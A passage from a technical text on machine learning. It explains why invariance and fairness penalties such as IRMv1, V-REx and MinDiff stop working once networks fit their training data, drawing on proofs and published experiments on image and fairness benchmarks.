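Most researchers who want an invariant classifier add a penalty to the usual training loss instead of estimating spurious directions or combining averages. The penalty grows when the model behaves differently across environments. In the Gaussian model, with unlimited data, such a penalty singles out the invariant classifier. But it has little or no effect on a model that fits all its training data, because it compares the environments on examples the model has already memorised.

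### Three penalties

The training objective is the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where the user chooses $\lambda \ge 0$. $R_e(f)$ denotes the average loss of model $f$ in environment $e$.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, which nests one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, who introduced the idea, also proposed a practical substitute called IRMv1:

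$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{dv}R_e(v f)\Big|_{v=1}\right)^2.$$

The number $v$ multiplies all the model's scores. If the slope of the loss with respect to $v$ is not zero in some environment, scaling every score up or down would lower the loss there, so the model is underconfident or overconfident in that environment. Fixing $v$ at 1 doesn't restrict the model, since the model can rescale its own scores.

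In the Gaussian model with logistic loss, the log-odds formula in the first section gives a best multiplier of $2m_e/(\sigma^2\|w\|^2)$ in environment $e$, where $m_e$ is the mean score of the positive examples. The penalty is zero only if the multiplier is 1 in both environments (or if $w = 0$), which requires $m_1 = m_2$ and therefore $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$.

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises the variance of the losses across $m$ environments:

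$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

Requiring equal losses across environments also leads to $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$ in the Gaussian model. It works poorly when the labels in one environment are inherently noisier than in another, because equal losses then require worse predictions in the cleaner environment.

MinDiff comes from fairness research. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, compared the predicted probabilities in two groups among examples with the same label. If $p$ and $p'$ are predictions from one group and $q$ and $q'$ from the other, their penalty is

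$$\mathrm{MMD} = \text{mean } k(p,p') - 2\,\text{mean } k(p,q) + \text{mean } k(q,q'), \qquad k(p,q) = e^{-(p-q)^2/\ell^2}.$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The function $k$ measures how similar two predictions are, and Prost and colleagues set its width $\ell$ to 0.1. When both groups have the same distribution of predictions, the three terms cancel. Prost and colleagues applied the penalty to negative examples, to equalise false positive rates. The MinDiff experiments below apply it to positive examples, to reduce the gap in false negative rates that Equal Opportunity addresses.

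### Successes on models that do not fit their data

The best-known success of IRMv1 and V-REx is on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones when each digit is coloured red or green. Colour predicts the label well in the two training environments, where 80% and 90% of green digits are high, but only 10% of green digits are high at test time. A classifier that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, compared with 70.8% and 66.9% for IRMv1 and 71.5% and 68.7% for V-REx. The penalties therefore improved test accuracy here with classifiers that got nearly three in ten training examples wrong.

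MinDiff's early results are similar. Prost and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units on Adult, an income dataset of about 40,000 people. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.12. With the MMD penalty, the gap fell below 0.01 and accuracy stayed above 83%. In a production classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with an older correlation-based penalty and 2.82 times with the MMD penalty.

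Invariance penalties have a weaker record on larger networks. DomainBed is a test suite that compares methods under equal conditions. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ordinary training, IRM and V-REx scored 52.0%, 51.8% and 52.1% on its version of Colored MNIST. On three other image benchmarks, the methods were within 1.4 percentage points of each other.

Memorisation does not explain every failure. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training even with exact knowledge of the losses. In that case, the model relies more on the varying feature as $\lambda$ grows, and adding similar training environments does not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes IRM in large networks as "one bias among many" and says that the choice of settings and the coverage of the data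 can matter as much as the choice of method. The penalties are still standard baselines. *EmoPhone* (2026), which introduces a dataset for recognising emotions from phones and wearables, compares against IRM and V-REx, among others, using the same small network for every method.

### A perfect fit leaves no gap to penalise

All three penalties can vanish because the model has fitted its training data, whatever features it used. Suppose a linear classifier gives every training example in environment 1 a score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ of 2, and every one in environment 2 a score of 1. It classifies every example correctly but treats the environments differently. Further training mostly lengthens $w$, which multiplies all the scores by the same factor. The table shows the logistic loss and the two penalties as $w$ grows.

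| Scores in environments 1 and 2 | Sum of losses | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.44 | 0.0087 | 0.13 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.0068 | 0.000011 | 0.0011 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

The direction of $w$ is the same in every row, so the dependence on the spurious feature is too. The penalties shrink roughly as the square of the loss, so they become negligible even compared with the loss, and a larger $\lambda$ only delays this.

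Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a general bound of this kind for IRMv1. If the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared slope in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change with $v$. A model that reaches a low loss through spurious features therefore passes the test for invariance. To fix this, they compute the squared slope for each example separately and extrapolate the result to imagined environments that differ more than the real ones. They report that this outperforms earlier variants of IRM on four image datasets with overparameterised networks. However, their penalty also goes to zero once every training example has a large score, so any benefit must come from earlier in training.

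MinDiff vanishes because its inputs are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to all positive examples in one group and 0.7 to all those in the other, the MMD is 1.96. If training raises these probabilities to 0.999 and 0.997, the MMD drops to 0.0008, while the difference in the underlying scores (the log-odds) falls only from 1.35 to 1.10.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, call the result an "illusion of fairness". They point out that the argument applies to error-based criteria but not to demographic parity. A classifier that gets every CelebA training image right still labels women blond 22 percentage points more often than men, so a penalty on that gap would remain nonzero.

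IRMv1 and V-REx may also be weak at the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a model in which the weight on a feature is the product of two parameters, both initially near zero. The ordinary loss changes at second order in those parameters, while the IRMv1 penalty changes only at fourth order, as does the V-REx penalty if the environments start with equal losses. In this model, the penalties therefore have little influence on which features the network learns first.

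### IRMv1 and the maximum-margin classifier

A vanishing penalty could still influence which of the many perfect fits a learner ends up with. The impossibility theorem covers only classifiers that keep a certain margin, so IRMv1 might escape it by settling on one with a very small margin. Wald and colleagues prove a result, Claim 1, that points the other way. They add weight decay to the objective and ask what happens as it fades out:

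$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \lambda_1\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{dv}\mathcal{L}_e(v w)\Big|_{v=1}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\|w\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss over all the training data and $\mathcal{L}_e$ the average over environment $e$. If some linear classifier separates the data, any direction that the minimisers approach as $\lambda_2 \to 0$ is that of the maximum-margin classifier. The claim does not need Gaussian data and allows any number of environments, which Wald and colleagues take to be of equal size for simplicity. It holds for logistic loss and other losses that fall off exponentially. (The paper prints the penalty without the square but squares it in the proof. The argument works either way.)

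The proof has three steps.

1. **The minimisers grow without limit.** Lengthening a separating $w$ sends the loss and the penalty to zero. If the length grows slowly enough as $\lambda_2$ shrinks, the weight-decay term goes to zero too. The minimum of the whole objective therefore approaches zero. The loss is always positive and can approach zero only if every score goes to infinity, so $\|w\|$ must go to infinity.
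2. **At a great length, a larger margin wins.** Take two directions whose nearest training points lie at distances 1 and 0.9 from the boundary, with 900 examples. At length 200, the average loss is at most $e^{-200}$ for the first direction and at least $e^{-180}/900$ for the second, which is more than 500,000 times larger. The penalty behaves in the same way. For logistic loss, the slope in an environment is minus the average of $s_i/(1+e^{s_i})$ over its examples, where $s_i$ is the score of example $i$. If the classifier separates the data, all these terms have the same sign and none can cancel, so the examples nearest the boundary dominate.
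3. **Nothing else can be a limit.** If the minimisers approached a direction with less than the maximum margin, the maximum-margin direction would eventually give a lower objective at the same length, which contradicts their being minimisers.

The second step also explains why IRMv1 can work on data that no classifier separates. A misclassified example has a negative score and contributes to the slope with the opposite sign. The slope can then be zero at a finite length, where overconfident errors balance underconfident correct answers. IRMv1 compares this balance across environments, and the balance requires training errors. Without them, the penalty only rewards a larger margin, whatever the value of $\lambda_1$.

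Under the conditions of the impossibility theorem, the maximum margin is well above the required $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, so the theorem applies to the limit of IRMv1 and its robust error is at least 1/2 with high probability. Claim 1 concerns exact minimisers, and gradient descent might not reach one because the IRMv1 objective is not convex. In simulations by Wald and colleagues, IRMv1 without weight decay came very close to the maximum-margin classifier, as did V-REx.

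### Equal scores through memorisation

A learner could try to avoid the vanishing penalty by requiring mean scores, which have no upper limit, to be exactly equal. Algorithm 1 imposes this constraint using two weights and held-out data. A classifier with a separate weight for every training example can satisfy the same constraint on its training data while keeping the spurious direction.

Take the worked case from the earlier sections, with 800 examples at $\theta_1 = 1$ and 100 at $\theta_2 = 0$, and write the classifier as $w = \sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i$ again, so that each training score is $\beta_i$ plus the contributions of the two signals. Let all the weights in environment 1 equal 1. The spurious signal then raises the scores in environment 1 by $800\,r_s^2 \approx 0.014$. Giving each example in environment 2 a weight of 1.014 makes up the difference. The table shows the mean scores on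 the training examples and on new ones, with chance overlaps ignored. (These values follow from the model. Wald and colleagues do not report them.)

| Examples | Memorised noise | Spurious signal | Core signal | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, environment 1 | 1.0000 | 0.0139 | 0.0002 | 1.0141 |
| Training, environment 2 | 1.0139 | 0 | 0.0002 | 1.0141 |
| New, environment 1 | 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0002 | 0.0141 |
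| New, environment 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The mean scores are exactly equal on the training data, but on new data one is 72 times the other, and the robust error is above one half.

A stricter comparison would not help. With tiny further adjustments for the chance overlaps, this classifier gives all 900 training examples exactly the same score. It is the maximum-margin classifier, because all the examples are equally close to the boundary and have positive weights. Any penalty that compares the score distributions of same-label training examples between environments is therefore zero for a classifier that ordinary training already reaches.

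Comparing scores on held-out examples removes the memorised term, but the problem returns if the learner tunes all of $w$ on those examples, because their noise then enters $w$ as well. Algorithm 1 avoids this by having only two weights in its second stage.

### Fairness penalties on chest X-rays

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tried both kinds of penalty on a deep network. They trained it to recognise five findings in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, and measured the difference in AUC between men and women. Some penalties acted on the training images and others on a separate validation set, but all of them allowed the whole network to change. The table gives the gap averaged over the five findings.

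| Penalty | Images it acts on | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | Training | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized Odds | Training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | Training | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss | Validation | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized Odds | Validation | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
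| Disparate impact | Validation | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

The gap on the training images was almost zero even without a penalty, as expected from the argument about perfect fits. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the penalties can make a network less fair than ordinary training does. That conclusion is based on a test set of only 234 images, where an AUC for one sex and one finding is very uncertain. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the gap stayed between 0.005 and 0.011 under every penalty in the table. It is safer to conclude that the penalties changed very little. Their one apparent success, equal loss on the training images, came with a larger disparity between age groups.

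The experiment is also weak evidence that the network memorised the validation images. Penalties applied to those images did not reduce the AUC gap on them, although they did not target AUC. The same group found a clearer case of overfitting in face recognition. A penalty on the difference in losses made a network fairer on its training images but much less accurate, and it barely changed the gap between men and women on new faces.

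*Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) responds to these failures by tuning only the last layer, which makes the procedure more like the second stage of Algorithm 1.

### The simulation of Wald and colleagues

Wald and colleagues tested the theory on data from the Gaussian model, with $N_1 = 800$, $N_2 = 100$, $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$, $r_c = 1$ and $r_s = 2$. (Their text assigns both lengths to $r_c$, but a figure caption has them right.) They ran each setting with 15 random seeds. As they increased the dimension $d$, they changed the noise so that $(r_c/\sigma)^2$ rose in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$. This keeps the core term in the error of a plain average constant once the noise dominates, so a decline in robustness at high $d$ is not simply due to noise hiding the core signal.

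They compared ordinary training with five methods from the DomainBed software:

- IRMv1 and V-REx.
- MMD and CORAL, which penalise differences between the environments' feature distributions. CORAL compares covariances.
- GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst environment instead of adding a penalty.

At low dimensions, where no method fitted all the training data, the invariance penalties gave clearly better robust accuracy than ordinary training. Above roughly 100 dimensions, the models trained with these penalties began to fit all the training data, and their advantage shrank. At the highest dimensions, they all performed close to ordinary training, and IRMv1 was almost identical to it. MMD and CORAL did not maximise the margin, but they still separated the data with a margin that did not vanish. Their robust accuracy also fell. Algorithm 1 did not fit all the training data, and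 it learned robust classifiers as the dimension grew.

Under the model, the other methods should end up near the plain average of $yx$, because the maximum-margin classifier gives the examples nearly equal weights as they become nearly orthogonal, and so approaches that average. The first section showed that, with these sample sizes and signals, the average has a robust error above one half.

In the simulations, the second stage of Algorithm 1 fits the two weights with a V-REx penalty, whereas the version in the proof constrains the mean scores to be equal. The penalty can work at this stage because a classifier with two adjustable weights generally cannot fit hundreds of examples perfectly, so some loss remains to compare across environments.

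### Algorithm 1 on Waterbirds

In a test on images, Wald and colleagues used a fixed ResNet-18, a small pretrained image network, to turn each Waterbirds photograph into 512 numbers. They multiplied these by a random matrix with $d$ rows, set negative results to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting $d$ features. Varying $d$ from 50 to 2,500 changed how closely the classifier could fit the 4,795 training images. The classifier reached a perfect fit at about $d = 1{,}000$.

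The experiment compared photographs with land and water backgrounds by the gap in their false negative rates, the shares of waterbirds that the classifier missed. Each method ran 25 times, with MinDiff at $\lambda = 5$ and without it. For a single classifier trained on all the images, the penalty reduced the gap when $d$ was below 1,000 but not when it was above. For the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by a relative 20% on average, and the reduction did not depend on $d$.

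This method departs from the proved algorithm in three ways, which Wald and colleagues list in a footnote:

- Stage 1 trains a classifier on each group by minimising the usual loss, where the proof uses averages of $yx$.
- Both stages use the entire training set, because splitting it would leave too few examples for measuring the gap. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land.
- Stage 2 adds MinDiff to the loss and imposes no constraint.

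The second change matters most because the proof depends on fresh examples. Reusing the stage-1 examples failed in the Gaussian case because the signals were tiny compared with the memorised noise. A trained image network's features carry much stronger signals, which may be why reuse did less harm on Waterbirds.

The data also differ from the model in other ways. Even the largest $d$ was smaller than the number of training images, so the classifiers interpolated without being overparameterised in the sense of the theorem. Each environment has a single background, so the spurious feature is constant within it and the label rates differ instead. Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the training images with land backgrounds and 85% of those with water backgrounds. The experiment shows that the two-stage idea can be useful outside the Gaussian model, but it does not test the guarantee. The 20% relative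 reduction also leaves most of the gap.

### MinDiff on networks of different sizes

Veldanda and colleagues made the most systematic study of a penalty on both sides of the interpolation threshold. In 2022 they tested MinDiff, which they expected many developers to adopt by default because it is the main method in TensorFlow's Responsible AI toolkit for making a model fairer during training. Their networks were small by today's standards. On Waterbirds they used nearly the same random features as Wald and colleagues, with widths from 10 to 10,000. On CelebA they trained a complete 18-layer network to recognise blond hair and varied the number of channels in its first block from 1 to 64. The networks began to fit all their training data at a width of 400 on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA.

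On Waterbirds, MinDiff substantially reduced the gap in false negative rates below the threshold and had no effect above it. The table shows the gap between blond men and blond women on CelebA, in percentage points, and the overall test error.

| Width | Gap without MinDiff | Gap with λ = 1.5 | Error without MinDiff | Error with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 47.4 | 43.1 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
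| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 19 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 55 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

Only the smallest network in the table improved much, and its remaining gap was still 37 points (95% confidence interval about ±6 points). The contrast at the threshold is less sharp than on Waterbirds, because the network of width 9 gained about as little as those of widths 19 and 55.

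The training curves support the explanation that the penalty stops having an effect once the model fits its training data. In a large network trained on CelebA with $\lambda = 1.5$, the ordinary loss and the gap on the training data both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps, and nothing changed after that. In a small network, the training gap stayed positive throughout.

### Keeping the penalty active

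If the penalty stops having an effect once a model fits its training data perfectly, preventing that fit should keep the penalty active. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with four methods of preventing a perfect fit: weight decay, early stopping, smaller batches and flooding.

Flooding comes from *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020). It replaces the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$ with

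$$|\mathcal{L} - b| + b,$$

where $b$ is the "flood level". Above $b$ nothing changes. Below $b$ the sign of the gradient flips, so training pushes the loss back up and it hovers around $b$. At $b = 0.1$ the network assigns the correct label a probability of about 0.9 on (geometric) average, which leaves room for the groups to differ. Weight decay and early stopping control the loss only indirectly, and a small amount of weight decay does not keep an overparameterised network from reaching a loss near zero.

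To compare the methods, Veldanda and colleagues used validation data to choose separate cut-offs for men and women that minimized error while keeping the gap within 10 percentage points. The table gives the resulting test error on CelebA, with $\lambda = 1.5$ wherever MinDiff is used.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff alone | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
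| With weight decay 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| With weight decay 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| With early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| With flooding at 0.05 | 6.28% | 6.30% | 5.49% |
| With flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

MinDiff alone made the widest network slightly worse. Flooding at 0.1 brought its error down to 4.67%, the lowest in the table, and early stopping did almost as well. Weight decay was harder to set because the stronger value helped at width 19 but hurt at width 64, where the weaker value helped. Neither early stopping nor flooding made much difference to the smallest network, which never fitted its training data.

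The effect of early stopping depends heavily on the stopping criterion. The figures above come from stopping when the ordinary validation loss began to rise. When the criterion included the MinDiff term, the error at width 64 was 6.80%, worse than with no early stopping. This may be because an untrained network makes random predictions and so has almost no gap between groups. The MinDiff term then rises as soon as the network starts to learn, which could end training too early.

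The ranking changed on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay substantially reduced the error of all the overparameterised models and of those just below the threshold, while flooding helped only a little. On both datasets, using batches of 8 or 32 images instead of 128 helped only near the threshold. Smaller batches move the threshold to somewhat larger widths, so MinDiff works on slightly wider networks, but the widest ones still fit all their training data.

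The CelebA comparison has no control with early stopping or flooding but without the MinDiff penalty, so the gains could come from the looser fit alone. The results for different values of $\lambda$ only partly separate the two effects. With early stopping at width 64, the error fell from 5.45% to 4.79% and 4.70% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 1.0 and 1.5, so the penalty seems to contribute. With flooding at 0.1, the corresponding errors were 4.80%, 4.77% and 4.67%. These differences are well within the uncertainty, so most of that gain may come from the looser fit.

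## Weight decay and early stopping without an invariance constraint

Weight decay and early stopping limit how closely a model fits its data, and neither requires environment labels, but they are not enough to make a classifier robust in the Gaussian model. Both keep the classifier's norm small, and a classifier with a small norm reduces its training loss fastest by using the strongest signal, which may be the spurious one. They might be enough in other settings. In the MinDiff experiments on CelebA, early stopping and flooding lowered the error of the widest network, and much of that gain may have come from the looser fit alone.

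### The first step of training

The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s = y\,(w\cdot x)$ is an example's score. At $w = 0$ every score is zero, so every example influences the gradient equally. The gradient is $-\bar{w}/2$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of $yx$ over the pooled training data, so one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta\bar{w}/2$.

Very strong weight decay leads in the same direction. If the learner adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the average loss, the minimiser satisfies

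$$\lambda w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{y_i x_i}{1 + e^{s_i}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is large, $w$ is short and all the scores are close to zero. Each denominator is then close to 2, and $w \approx \bar{w}/(2\lambda)$.

The first section showed where this average points. With 800 examples at $\theta = 1$, 100 at $\theta = 0$ and a spurious signal twice as long as the core signal, its spurious component is about 3.6 times its core component. One gradient step or very strong weight decay therefore gives a robust error above 1/2. (This result and the later calculations on the Gaussian model follow from its definition. Wald and colleagues do not report them.)

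In the regime of the impossibility theorem, even a learner that stops after one small step interpolates the training data. By Proposition 3, $\bar{w}$ separates the data with a margin of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the training error is already zero, although the average loss has barely moved from its starting value of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Shrinking $w$ changes the loss but not the normalised margin, so a high training loss is not evidence that a learner falls outside the theorem's scope.

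### Between very strong weight decay and none

A moderate amount of weight decay might still do better than either extreme. The equation above rules this out for the worked case from the earlier sections, in which the signals are very short compared with the noise. It expresses the classifier as a weighted sum of the training examples, with positive weights that are larger for examples with lower scores. If chance overlaps are ignored, all the examples in environment 1 have the same weight $\beta_1$, all those in environment 2 have the same weight $\beta_2$, and their scores differ by

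$$s_1 - s_2 = \beta_1(1 + N_1r_s^2) - \beta_2.$$

If $\beta_2$ were smaller than $\beta_1$, then $s_1$ would exceed $s_2$ and the examples in environment 2 would have the larger weight, a contradiction. If $\beta_2$ were larger than $\beta_1(1 + N_1r_s^2)$, then $s_1$ would be below $s_2$ and the examples in environment 1 would have the larger weight, again a contradiction. So for every $\lambda$, $\beta_2/\beta_1$ lies between 1 and $1 + N_1r_s^2 \approx 1.014$, and the spurious component of $w$ is between 71.0 and 71.1 times its core component. The same bounds hold throughout gradient descent with small steps, so tuning the weight decay or the stopping time changes the classifier's length but barely changes its direction.

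Weight decay changes the classifier's direction when the signals are strong compared with the noise, but increasing it makes the classifier less robust. The table assumes $r_c = 1$, $r_s = 2$, and negligible noise, with eight ninths of the data at $\theta = 1$ and one ninth at $\theta = 0$.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Spurious component divided by core component |
|---|---|
| Very large | 3.56 |
| 1 | 3.27 |
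| 0.1 | 2.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 |

As $\lambda$ decreases, the ratio falls below 1 at $\lambda \approx 0.0018$. In an environment with $\theta = -1$, the classifier gets nearly everything wrong above that value and nearly everything right below it. With weak decay, the classifier soon has high scores on the examples in environment 1, and their loss almost vanishes. The remaining loss comes from environment 2, where only the core direction helps. Strong decay stops training before the loss from environment 1 gets that small. In this low-noise setting, the learner therefore needs to fit its data more closely.

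### What early stopping is proved to achieve

There is nevertheless a strong theoretical case for early stopping when the test data resemble the training data. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study inputs from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The label is random, with

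$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y\,(x\cdot w^*)}}$$

for some fixed vector $w^*$. They are mainly interested in problems where the labels contain a constant amount of noise, so that even $w^*$ makes errors, and where the inputs have at least as many effective dimensions as there are examples, so that a linear classifier can fit every noisy label.

The positive result concerns gradient descent started from zero. Training stops when the training loss falls to that of $w^*$, or of a simplified $w^*$ that keeps only its $k$ most important components. Then, for every problem of this form, the expected logistic loss on new data approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples $n$ grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Computing this stopping time requires knowing $w^*$, so the theorem describes gradient descent with an ideally tuned stopping time. If training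 continues forever, the weight vector converges in direction but its length grows without limit. The logistic loss on new data then goes to infinity, because some errors are unavoidable and the classifier makes them with ever greater confidence.

Growing confidence does not affect the error rate, which depends only on the direction of $w$, so Wu and colleagues prove a separate bound for it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every linear classifier that gets all $n$ training labels right has an error rate that exceeds the best possible one by at least

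$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The bound requires that the label depend on only a few directions, that $n$ be somewhat larger than their number, and that the rank of $\Sigma$ be of the order of $n\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)$.

Because of the logarithm, this bound shrinks so slowly that halving it requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. For early stopping, the general upper bound on the excess error falls like $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, if $w^*$ has finite length and the scale of the problem stays fixed. Halving that bound takes about sixteen times as many examples. Wu and colleagues summarize this difference by saying that early stopping needs polynomially many examples and interpolation exponentially many.

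Their lower bound, like the malign-overfitting theorem, covers every interpolating linear classifier. It requires only a positive score on each training example, not a fixed margin. But the harm comes from fitting noisy labels, and the excess error still goes to zero eventually. In the malign-overfitting theorem, the labels are almost noiseless and the robust error is at least 1/2.

Wu and colleagues also draw their test data from the training distribution, so early stopping brings the learner close to the best classifier for that distribution. In the Gaussian model with two environments, the log-odds of a positive label within an environment are $2(\mu_c + \theta\mu_s)\cdot x/\sigma^2$, so the best classifier for data at $\theta = 1$ makes full use of the spurious direction. A learner that approaches this classifier avoids overfitting but is not invariant.

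### How closely early stopping resembles weight decay

Wu and colleagues also compare gradient descent directly with weight decay. For any convex and smooth loss, they match $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with a weight decay of $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is small enough for the loss. The two solutions lie within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. The first-step calculation above agrees with this matching, since both methods give $\eta\bar{w}/2$ at $t = 1$ and small $\eta$.

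On separable data the two paths converge to the same maximum-margin direction. The distance between them shrinks to zero when the examples with positive weight in the maximum-margin classifier span the same space as all the examples. In other cases it can grow without limit, as Wu and colleagues show with a dataset of two points.

A 45-degree bound is too loose to extend a robustness guarantee from one method to the other. For example, a classifier halfway between the core and spurious directions is 45 degrees from the invariant one, but if $r_s = 2r_c$, its spurious component is twice its core component and its robust error exceeds 1/2.

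### Ridge strength and reliance on a spurious feature

The low-noise table above suggests that weight decay can increase reliance on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. In their model, each input has a core part and a spurious part, each with $d$ coordinates. The label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. The spurious part is correlated with the core part but does not itself affect the label. For example, in a photograph of a boat in front of blue water, the boat is the core part and the water is the spurious part.

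To measure how much a model relies on the spurious background, they keep the background, replace the core part of the input with an unrelated one, such as a truck, and compute the covariance $\mathcal{C}$ between the model's output and the original label. Any remaining covariance must come from the background. A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal{C} = 0$.

Without weight decay and with more examples than dimensions, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average over the label noise. Ordinary least squares recovers the true coefficients apart from an error caused by that noise, and the true coefficients on the spurious part are zero. With a ridge penalty $\lambda > 0$, and with $n$ and $d$ large and of the same order, $\mathcal{C}$ is close to

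$$\theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}P_s\Sigma\,\theta^*, \qquad\text{where}\quad 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big((\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, $\theta^*$ holds the true coefficients, and $P_s$ keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty $\tau$ grows with $\lambda$.

The formula becomes simple when all coordinates have variance 1 and each core coordinate has one spurious partner, with which it has correlation $\alpha$:

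$$\mathcal{C} \approx \frac{\alpha^2\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2}.$$

It starts at zero, rises to a maximum of $\tfrac12\big(1 - \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\big)$ at $\tau = \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$, and then falls again. The next table evaluates this case for $\alpha = 0.8$, noise variance 1 and ten examples per core coordinate. The test loss is the mean squared error on new data from the training distribution, and no predictor can bring it below 1. (Bombari and Mondelli give the general formulas but not this example.)

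| Ridge penalty $\lambda$ | Test loss | Reliance $\mathcal{C}$ | Spurious coefficient divided by core coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.54 | 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4.8 | 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

The test loss is lowest at $\lambda \approx 0.20$, where the model already relies considerably on the spurious part. Anyone who tunes the penalty on data from the training distribution will therefore choose a model that uses the background. Bombari and Mondelli prove more generally that if the core coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough examples, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and rising. Their sufficient condition would require about 1,100 examples per core coordinate in this example, although the conclusion already holds with ten.

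$\mathcal{C}$ falls at large penalties because a heavy penalty shrinks all the model's outputs, and $\mathcal{C}$, a covariance, shrinks with them. The fall is therefore not a return to robustness. The last column, which compares the coefficients with each other, keeps rising towards $\alpha = 0.8$. In the limit of large penalties, the ridge solution is proportional to the average of label times input, the counterpart of $\bar{w}$ in classification.

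Removing the penalty works here because the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the core part contains. In the Gaussian model of Wald and colleagues, by contrast, the core signal is noisy, so a spurious feature with $\theta = 1$ does add information within its environment. A regression on that environment would use the feature at any penalty, including zero.

Removing the penalty also fails in overparameterised models. Bombari and Mondelli analyse random features, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose $p$ outputs feed a trainable linear layer. When $p$ grows sufficiently faster than $n$, its predictions match those of linear ridge regression with the penalty

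$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right).$$

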